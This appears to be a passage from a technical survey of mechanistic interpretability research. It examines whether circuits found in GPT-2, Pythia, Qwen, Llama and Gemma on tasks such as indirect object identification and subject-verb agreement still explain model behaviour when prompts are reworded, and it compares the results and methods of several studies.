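Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding (saying which object is in a given box) and sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names). They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did poorly. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They then compared variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models:

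| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest shortfalls came from entity binding in Qwen, with eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The first-object circuit still scored 0.68 to 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh objects, so most of the drop came at the last position. The eighth-object circuit did better on first-object questions than the first-object circuit did, so the pair counts as one-way transfer.

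Some one-way results probably reflect a weak circuit rather than a different mechanism. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scored 0.44 on lists of eight, far below the eight-object circuit's 1.06. But it scored only 0.41 on its own three-object lists, so its performance didn't drop on the longer ones. The shortfall Δ can be just as large when a good circuit fails on new prompts. Also reporting the drop in the circuit's own score, f(Cᵢ, Dᵢ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ), helps tell the two cases apart.

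The seven two-way failures also vary in strength. Three, one per model, came from replacing names in IOI with labels such as "Person X". One was between two harder versions of IOI in Llama, and three were between the last position and an earlier one in entity binding. In Qwen, the eighth-object circuit fell short on fourth-object questions by 5.9 points, barely above the floor of 5.3. On third-object questions, it scored 0.96 and the third-object circuit scored 1.08. That counts as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. I find the failures from label changes in GPT-2 small and Llama, and between the first and eighth positions in Llama, more convincing because the shortfalls in both directions exceed the floor by several points.

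By my count, 117 of the 136 pairs change how much material the prompt contains or which item it asks about, so they aren't rewordings in the narrow sense. Another 14 change only name order, grammatical voice, punctuation or phrasing, and none of those failed in both directions. The remaining five change how the prompt labels or writes its items, and three of those failed in both directions.

Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for the transfer test. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. The overlap between two halves of the same variant was 0.58.

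### Circuits that combine two mechanisms

A transfer test can miss a difference between two conditions if the circuit comes from a dataset that mixes them. The circuit found on the mixture of addition and box questions described earlier was faithful to both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other. Rai and colleagues found that 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. So the mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two existing circuits rather than a third mechanism common to both tasks.

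This happens because discovery methods average each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that matters greatly for half of them and not at all for the rest keeps half its score, which may still be well above the cutoff. The mixture needn't be even. In GPT-2 small, once IOI prompts made up 40% of a mixture with sequence completion, the resulting circuit was as faithful on IOI as a dedicated one. With plain EAP in Llama, however, the circuit from the addition and box mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the box questions.

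Pooling can also make edges look indispensable. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges described above, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on a set of IOI prompts containing both name orders. It still found circuits that worked well on each name order separately.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. In their version, they:

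1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt.
2. Keep, for each prompt, the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these sets to 20 dimensions and cluster the prompts.
4. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Circuits from these clusters clearly separated the two variants in four of the seven cases. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

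For comparisons within a task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic criterion produced too many clusters. Someone looking for an unknown number of mechanisms couldn't do this. The method groups prompts by their edges, so it could also separate prompts that use different edges for the same computation. The clusters are therefore hypotheses, and the circuits found for them still need a transfer test.

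### Different edges for the same copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization, in which circuits look specialised for different inputs but do the same work on all of them. They extracted their 75 Pythia circuits using prompts that list five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then repeat the first five. The model has to supply the target. All prompts have this layout, but the words come from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

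To find out what the differing edges do, they started from the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

This ratio would be far below 1 if the added edges were specialised. In Pythia-1.4b, adding the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency in the other models ranged from 81% to 96%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

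The shared core that recovers nearly all of a circuit's performance consists of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. The edges found in all five recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, probably because this stricter rule discards an edge if even one search kept a substitute instead.

Each circuit had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, on its own condition. The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ablated activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts. I wouldn't put much weight on its disappearance, because zero ablation left the larger models near chance, with little room for an advantage to appear. A separate experiment that used no circuits is more persuasive. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another and checked whether the model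 then gave the first prompt's answer. Every model with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band made almost no difference.

The study shows another way to get one-way transfer without a change of mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of five models. Rai and colleagues kept all circuits the same size, so size can't explain their one-way results.

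A method that never detected specialisation would also have found none here, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on one group of components and recall on another. The same analysis then separated the two rules in all six:

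| | Same rule, repeated extraction | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer | 99.9% of original accuracy | Efficiency of −6% |

The negative figure means that edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other. The test can therefore detect at least some differences between circuits, but the difference between copying and recall is much larger than most rewordings are likely to produce.

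In the replication on subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. One of the five models had a statistically reliable advantage of 1.9 points on its own condition.

These experiments vary word frequency, not phrasing. Removing the ten unrelated words is the closest they come to a structural change, and transfer efficiency in Pythia-160m was still 96.7%. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so a circuit would transfer even if two conditions used the same edge at different positions. That matters more for rewording, which moves words around, than for prompts with a fixed layout. The study also doesn't test for specialised features inside a component, and its largest model has 1.4 billion parameters. It shows that finding different edges is weak evidence for different mechanisms, which is compatible with Rai and colleagues finding real transfer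 failures when prompts change in other ways.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A transfer test also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the edges the search selected, while source-level evaluation preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search selected two, source-level evaluation leaves all 100 intact.

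Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation of the core, the set of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core reached about 12% accuracy under edge-level evaluation and 85 percentage points more under source-level evaluation. The increase was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 points.

Source-level evaluation can also make a transfer test meaningless. In the discussion of overlap, one circuit had edges 1→3 and 2→4 and the other had 1→4 and 2→3. Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of components 1 and 2, which makes the two circuits identical, so each would appear to transfer perfectly to the other's prompts.

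### An order for the tests

To separate a change of mechanism from an artefact of discovery, I would run the tests in this order:

1. **Check each circuit on its own wording.** The model should answer both wordings correctly, and each circuit should be faithful at the edge level. With plain EAP, 17 of the 59 circuits that Rai and colleagues tested scored below 0.3 on their own prompts. Nothing follows when such a circuit fails elsewhere.
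2. **Repeat the extraction.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. If circuits from different wordings overlap as much as circuits from the same wording, there is no difference in edges to explain.
3. **Test transfer in both directions.** The noise estimate should include repeated extractions as well as resampled test prompts. A circuit from an unrelated task gives a baseline, which can be high: in Llama, the circuit for box questions scored 0.50 on IOI.
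4. **Try to make a failure go away.** Larger circuits may restore an edge that fell just below the cutoff, and a different ablation method may remove an effect of the corrupted prompts. If the failure remains, add the edges specific to each wording to the shared core. Edges that belong to a different mechanism should help their own wording much more than the other.
5. **Look inside circuits that do transfer.** Position-specific patching can show whether the components act on corresponding words. It is also worth comparing the signals they receive, since head 9.9 in GPT-2 small finds the right name in both IOI name orders but responds to different signals.

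## Changing the sentence in indirect object identification

If GPT-2 small solves indirect object identification (IOI) by outputting the name that doesn't repeat, a sentence that repeats both names should defeat it. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences on the full model but not on their circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both on 200 prompts of each of these kinds:

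- **Base:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", with nothing added
- **DoubleIO:** the base sentence with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink
- **TripleIO:** the DoubleIO sentence with "Mary sat on a bench" inserted as well

The right answer is always "Mary", but dropping only the most repeated name from the TripleIO sentence would leave "John".

GPT-2 small still favoured the right name on average, though by less. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain:

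| Prompts | Logit difference, original circuit | Logit difference, full model | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The last column is a simple measure of faithfulness, so 2.586 is a bad score. The circuit doesn't do what the full model does on TripleIO prompts.

Nainani and colleagues write that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. They seem to have converted the average logit difference into a probability, since 1/(1 + e^−2.118) = 0.89, instead of counting right answers. The number therefore can't be compared with the error rate that Wang and colleagues counted on similar sentences.

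### Why the circuit did better than the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to how researchers run a circuit on its own. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads and induction heads receive input from only one repeated name, the second "John". Ablation replaces their activity at other names with averages, which does little harm on base prompts, where only "John" repeats. On DoubleIO prompts, the same heads in the full model also detect that "Mary" repeats, and ablation deletes that information. The remaining activity always marks "John" as the name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention.

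The effect is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, it attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". The difference starts at duplicate token head 3.0 and reaches 8.6 through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still favours "Mary".

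S2 hacking needs two repeated names, but a circuit can also do better than the model on ordinary IOI prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the 884 of 100,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small chose the wrong name. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the original circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong; on the rest, the circuit chose the right name. The usual faithfulness score was 0.956, which did not reveal these disagreements.

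Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 nodes, each an attention head at one position. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors.

Some of the added heads read the object that John gives, which the task treats as filler. Inside the larger circuit, Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from a word like "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. For 68 of those prompts, the correction disappeared when the output of the S-inhibition heads was held fixed. Changing the object can therefore change the answer by altering the output of the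 same S-inhibition heads. These cases come from the roughly 1% of prompts that the model gets wrong, so they don't show how much the object matters on other prompts.

### The edges for a second repeated name

Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new sentences to find out how the full model handles them. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen later components and leaves its other outputs alone. The circuits they found use the same 26 heads and keep all 110 original edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so their edge overlaps with the original are 92% and 85%.

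The new edges carry information about the repeated "Mary" into the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads. This makes the circuit worse at the task, because the S-inhibition heads then suppress the right answer as well. On DoubleIO, the circuit's logit difference falls from 2.722 to 1.621, which is closer to the model's 2.118.

The 100% overlap in heads is less striking than it sounds, because Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and restored connections, which can't remove any heads. Their search for heads that directly affect the output is better evidence, because it found the original name movers and no strong new ones. A similar search found the original S-inhibition heads. Even so, the DoubleIO circuit leaves nearly a quarter of the model's logit difference unexplained.

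The order of the names mattered a lot. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 is responsible, since it attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first. But marking a name more strongly should make its repetition easier to detect, and the S-inhibition heads would then suppress it more. Putting "Mary" first should therefore reduce the logit difference, so something else must explain the increase.

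### How ACC++ traces a circuit

A list of heads and edges can't show whether a head responds to the same information in both name orders. ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), the method Franco and colleagues use to find signals, is designed to show this. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. It needs no corrupted prompts, which removes one difficulty in comparing wordings.

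1. **Choose a head and a pair of tokens.** The trace starts at the output, with the heads that contribute to the predicted name. One such head might attend from the final "to" (the destination, d) to "Kelly" (the source, s).
2. **Split the attention score into channels.** The singular value decomposition writes the head's query-key matrix as Ω = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. The score before normalisation is then Σₖ σₖ(xᵈ·uₖ)(vₖ·xˢ). Each k is a channel that contributes when the destination has content along uₖ and the source has content along vₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.
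3. **List the candidate signals.** Each earlier component's contribution to each channel is one candidate. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, this gives roughly 7,500 candidates.
4. **Rank them.** Integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, estimate how much each candidate contributes to the final attention weight. This accounts for softmax, the step that makes the weights on all available tokens add up to 1.
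5. **Remove the highest-ranked candidates** one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
6. **Move upstream.** Each signal gives an edge from the component that wrote it. If that component is an attention head, the same procedure explains where it attended.

The method searches for signals separately at the destination and the source. At the source, removing a candidate means removing what that component wrote in that channel at every source position, because all these positions compete for attention.

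A made-up example shows why the competition matters. Suppose that a head can attend to five tokens, and that four candidates contribute to its scores:

| Candidate | Added to the score for "Kelly" | Added to each other token's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The head initially puts 86% of its attention on "Kelly". Candidate D adds the most to the score for "Kelly", but it adds the same amount to every other token's score, so removing it would not change the attention and it ranks last. Removing A lowers the attention on "Kelly" to 60%, and removing B as well lowers it to 36%. If the threshold is 50%, A and B are the signals.

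For the English IOI prompts, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5/d, where d is now the number of tokens the head can attend to, so a head must give a token at least 2.5 times an even share of its attention. They chose 2.5 after plotting attention weights and finding a bend in the curve between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share. Lower values produce larger circuits, and they say the effect of this choice in other settings is unclear. If a head falls just above the threshold in one wording and just below it in another, the circuits will differ even though the head's attention has barely changed.

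ACC++ also explains only where heads attend. An MLP block can send a signal, but the method doesn't trace what caused the block to write it. To check that the signals matter, Franco and colleagues intervened on them. This affected IOI performance more than intervening on random signals did, even though the interventions barely changed the residual stream.

### Families of prompts with similar circuits

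Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 sentence templates and two name orders. They measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between every pair of circuits and repeatedly merged the closest groups. The resulting families of prompts depended on the model:

- In **GPT-2 small**, the main split was by name order. Prompts that name the indirect object first (ABBA) formed one family, and prompts that name the subject first (BABA) formed the other.
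- In **Pythia-160M**, circuits grouped mainly by sentence template, with little sign of a consistent split by name order.
- In **Gemma-2 2B**, there was some tendency to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed both orders and different templates.

The groups generally separated better when the comparison used edges instead of components, and better still when it also recorded which channel each edge used. A list of heads therefore leaves out much of the difference between wordings. GPT-2 small has 156 possible components, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible edge-channel pairs.

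Clear clusters show that circuits differ systematically, but the differences can be small. Two of Pythia's families come from nearly identical sentences. One begins "While Marco and William were working at the store" and has Marco give away a computer. The other begins "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station" and has Jack give away a snack. Both prompts stop at "to", just before the missing name.

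Most of the signals in these two circuits match closely, often in the same heads, but head 4.5 acts one additional time in the second sentence, attending from the final "to" to itself. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model has to tell this "to" apart from the one in "commuting to". If so, the rewording added a small task but left most of the mechanism unchanged.

The reverse happens in Gemma. Franco and colleagues compared sentences from two templates whose clusters overlap, one beginning "The [place] [John] and [Mary] went to had a [object]" and the other "Friends [John] and [Mary] found a [object]". Head 5.0 received almost the same signal in both, but the signals to heads 1.4 and 8.1 had weak or near-zero similarity across the two templates. Some heads can therefore respond to different things in sentences from the same family.

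Gemma-2 2B, the largest model in this comparison, has the least tidy families. Three models, all small by current standards, are not enough to show whether size is the reason.

### Head 9.9 in the two name orders

To compare families, Franco and colleagues represent each one by the prompt whose circuit is closest on average to the circuits of the other prompts in that family. For GPT-2 small, these are the two sentences from the discussion of signals, in which Jack gives Kelly a basketball (BABA) and Daniel gives Justin a snack (ABBA).

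In the BABA sentence, head 9.9 finds "Kelly" through the "second item in a parallel pair" signal, and head 8.6 supplies the matching content after reading from the second "Jack". The signal's label comes from other texts where it is strong, many of them technical, such as code that sets a ball's x and then y coordinate, or a passage about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2.

In the ABBA sentence, heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 mark "Justin" with more generic content, labelled roughly "structural or sequence-completing token". Head 8.6 writes content about parallel structures that mirror an earlier element, and head 9.9 attends to "Justin". Five MLP blocks also mark "Justin" as a proper noun in the ABBA sentence, as does head 0.8, and the same five blocks mark "Kelly" as a proper noun in the BABA sentence.

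The signals that head 9.9 receives at "to" in the two sentences have negative cosine similarity. The original circuit suggests a simpler explanation than GPT-2 small having two mechanisms for finding the right name. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position where the repeated name first appears. This name comes first in BABA and second in ABBA, so the two signals should be partly opposite even if the mechanism is the same. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position information, their formula gave a logit difference of −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the wrong name had the higher logit. We would expect this if the name movers use position information in the same way for both orders.

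The source side fits this explanation less well. If the two names carried only opposite position markers, the signals at "Kelly" and "Justin" should also point in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity was near zero. This suggests that at least some of the content differs in kind. Moving the signal at "to" from one name order into the other would directly test whether both orders share a mechanism. If they do, head 9.9 should switch to the other name.

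This comparison uses only one sentence per family, and the sentences differ in wording as well as name order. The labels, which a language model wrote, are even weaker evidence. For these two sentences, Franco and colleagues used a different labelling model from the one in their main analysis, Gemini 3 Flash, and didn't run the full evaluation. The text samples used to write the labels also favour content that directly attracts attention to a token, so the labels may miss signals that work by suppressing a competing token.

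### Same heads, different signals

The two studies appear to disagree, since Nainani and colleagues report that the circuit generalises well while Franco and colleagues report that prompts use different circuits. They changed different things and compared circuits at different levels:

| Level | Repeating the indirect object | Changing the name order |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Same 26 heads | Many shared, including 5.9, 8.6 and 9.9 |
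| Edges | All 110 kept, with 10 or 20 added | Families separate better than by components |
| Signals | Not compared | Nearly identical for 5.9, different for 9.9 |
| Algorithm | "Drop every repeated name" no longer gives an answer | "Avoid where the repeated name first stood" fits both orders |

A head can take part in every version because its weights allow it to respond to many kinds of content. Induction head 5.9 receives almost the same signals in both name orders, while 9.9 has the same job but receives different instructions. The reverse also occurs: the signal that reaches head 3.2 at the destination in the BABA sentence closely matches the one that reaches head 4.7 in the ABBA sentence. Counting shared heads would miss the change in 9.9 and would also miss what 3.2 and 4.7 have in common. (Franco and colleagues report that translated prompts also reuse components with different signals.)

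A circuit found on one name order can transfer to the other even if its edges carry different signals, because a transfer test keeps whatever passes along an edge. This may be why Rai and colleagues found no case in which changing only the name order or phrasing made transfer fail in both directions.

Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the template-dependent circuits they found with CEAP. They describe the variation as redundancy, as if the model had one algorithm for template A and another for template B, and cite the two circuits feeding head 9.9 as an example. They argue that a person could handle all the prompts with one procedure, so a model with several has compressed its training data poorly and is less intelligent than it could be.

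Head 9.9 is weak support for that argument if its two signals are two values of one position marker. Pythia also uses head 4.5, but this doesn't look like a separate algorithm either. Wu and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that nobody can test every template. Franco and colleagues' 15 templates all introduce two names together, repeat one of them, and end with someone giving or saying something to the other, so the two families in GPT-2 small may not cover sentences built in other ways.

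## Rewording in grammar, rating and question-answering tasks

Subject-verb agreement allows more varied sentence structures than the IOI templates do. The model is given the start of a sentence and should assign a higher probability to "likes" or "like" depending on the noun that controls the verb. That noun can be the last word given or several words back.

### Two groups of agreement sentences

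Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts. The prompts came from 15 sentence types, each with a singular and a plural version. The templates fell into two groups based on their circuits, which overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups.

The position of the noun that controls the verb might explain this. In six of the 15 types, that noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" (which could continue "likes"). In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The author next to the guards". When the noun comes last, its grammatical number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. Otherwise an attention head has to move that information there, so the two cases may need different edges. Noise in single-prompt circuits can't explain the lower overlap between groups, because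 it would lower the overlap within groups too.

This explanation is a guess that Wu and colleagues don't discuss. One pair of prompts with the noun in different places had an edge overlap of 0.126. This is low but about 11 times the chance level for circuits of that size, so position may not be the whole explanation.

Some of the other template differences have little to do with wording. In the greater-than task, Wu and colleagues compare nine templates that use the same sentence with a different tens digit in the starting year. The circuits for these templates form a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters.

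Sparse training doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". They compared a dense model with a sparse one that had a similar test loss and 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. On the quotation mark task, the average edge overlap between templates was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the "else" and "elif" task, it was 0.39 in both. Chance overlap was about 0.03, so the templates still shared many edges in both models.

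The copying circuits in Pythia worked on one another's prompts even though their edges differed. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' conclusions that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task and that steering may be unpredictable on new templates.

The evidence about steering is a transfer test on two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The score is the probability of verbs with the right number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong one:

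| | Senators prompt | Parent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the −0.224 as the circuit steering the model in the wrong direction, but the circuit may merely have failed to transfer. (They describe the score as a shift towards singular verbs, but "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular verb, so a negative score means that the model favoured plural ones.) They ran the circuit with everything outside it fixed at its values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. If the model handles that prompt correctly, a circuit that did nothing would also give a negative score. They don't report the corrupted prompt's score, so the two explanations can't be separated.

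Transfer seems to have worked in the other direction. The circuit from the parent prompt scored 0.257 on the senators prompt, where a circuit that did nothing should score below zero because the corrupted version of the prompt calls for a singular verb.

### An agreement circuit that works on other sentences

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, describe an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B that carries over to most of the sentence types they tried. It has only 18 neurons and one attention head:

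1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond strongly to plural nouns and stay near zero on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns.
2. Head 13.7 moves this information to the last word before the verb. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement.
3. At that last word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verb forms. Three support the right form and five work against it.

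Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences like "The guard near the doctors". They ranked neurons with relevance patching, added a few by hand, and removed three that made little difference. They don't claim the circuit is complete. Head 15.2, for example, also carries some information about grammatical number.

To test the circuit, they replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number, and left the rest of the model to run normally. They measured the agreement gap G, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms for the original sentence. The circuit's sufficiency is how far the swap moves this gap towards its value for the opposite sentence:

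sufficiency = (G(original) − G(swapped)) / (G(original) − G(opposite))

For the sentences used to find the circuit, the gap was 3.48 originally, −3.48 for the opposite sentence and −2.30 after the swap, which gives 5.78/6.96, or 83%. Necessity is the share of the original gap that disappears when the circuit's activations take their average values. Yao and colleagues measured both on other kinds of sentence:

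| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Subject only | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

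Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" left sufficiency between 81% and 88%. Sufficiency was 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs.

Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut sufficiency to 42%. After the swap, the original verb form still scored higher. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the last two layers may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. If so, the circuit could retrieve the subject's number in the same way and differ only in how it turns that number into a verb. They haven't searched for other output neurons in the adverb sentences, which would test this.

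Circuit activations from the longer templates worked well in the shortest template, "The guard", with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%, but activations from "The guard" reached only 53% to 59% in the longer templates. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's grammatical number to a later position. This may be why activations from "The guard" work less well in sentences that depend on head 13.7 to do that.

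Yao and colleagues also traced how the circuit developed during training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, when heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried most of the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the number of subject neurons needed for half the effect fell from an estimated 555 to 31, while accuracy dropped from 99% to 95%. A model can therefore perform similarly at two points in training while using different components.

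### Why the agreement studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the verdict:

| | Wu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1B |
| Parts of the circuit | Edges between heads and MLP blocks | Neurons and one head, at chosen word positions |
| Prompts used to find a circuit | One | 400 pairs from one template |
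| Main comparison | Shared edges | Effect of swapping activations |

The choice of sentences may matter as much as the method. Yao and colleagues' three longer templates all place the subject before the last word, and their close equivalents in Wu and colleagues' study are all among the nine types in which the noun comes earlier. Yao and colleagues' only template from the other six types is "The guard". Their circuit has its lowest necessity on this template, and activations taken from it work poorly in other sentences. If noun position does separate the two groups in GPT-2 small, the studies may largely agree about which sentences resemble each other.

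They would still disagree about the size of the difference. Wu and colleagues found almost no shared edges between their groups, while the circuit in Pythia-1B kept a sufficiency of 78% on "The guard". Running Yao and colleagues' swap on GPT-2 small, with sentences from both groups, would help show whether the model or the measurement explains this disagreement.

The swap is the more relevant test for steering because it changes a few parts of an otherwise normal model and checks what the model then predicts. It worked on relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences, which is evidence against the idea that steering generally fails on new templates. The adverb result supports a narrower warning that steering can fail without any obvious sign beforehand. The circuit worked less well with the adverb, even though the unmodified model's agreement gap was 3.70 there, slightly higher than without it.

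Neither study shows whether a complete circuit for agreement exists. Wu and colleagues mostly compared edges without testing whether different circuits perform the same function, and Yao and colleagues deliberately followed one route through the model.

### Rewording a rating prompt

Instructions are easier to reword without changing the task, because the text that the model has to judge can stay the same. Feldhus and colleagues did this for prompts that ask a model to rate something from 1 to 5. The tasks were grammatical acceptability (CoLA), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), and whether one statement follows from another (MNLI). They retraced the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B after two changes:

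- **Reworded instruction:** "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became a request to rate its grammatical acceptability, with the field labels unchanged.
- **Renamed labels:** labels such as "Sentence:" became "Input:", and the question was also phrased differently.

The table compares the top 100 edges with those of the original circuit, next to the split-half ceiling for the original prompts.

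| Model and task | Split-half overlap | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, acceptability | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, inference | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma, acceptability | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma, inference | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This is true on average, with 62% overlap between circuits after rewording and 65% between split halves of the data, but not for every task. On sentence similarity, the overlap after rewording was 16 to 18 points lower than the split-half overlap. In two other cases, it was 12 and 21 points higher.

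An overlap can exceed this ceiling because comparing reworded prompts involves less sampling noise than comparing split halves. The reworded prompts keep the texts being judged and change the words around them, while the split-half circuits come from different texts and from only half of a capped sample. Rewording may therefore have a real effect even where its overlap matches the ceiling.

Renaming the labels and rephrasing the question lowered the overlap by a further 11 to 28 points, to between 32% and 50%. This is close to the 24% to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues report between circuits for different rating tasks. The labels may matter because they mark where each text begins, and the method traces edges between particular positions before merging them. But the additional drop can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the question changed too.

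Components changed less than edges did. With renamed labels, 51% to 66% of the components in either circuit appeared in both. Feldhus and colleagues didn't test whether the circuit from one wording works on another, so the new edges could be alternative routes for the same judgement. (They did test transfer between answer formats, which is a larger change to the prompt.)

### Circuits for a single question

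A circuit averaged over hundreds of prompts may miss what a model does with a particular question. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) use rewording to look for a circuit that explains the answer to a single prompt.

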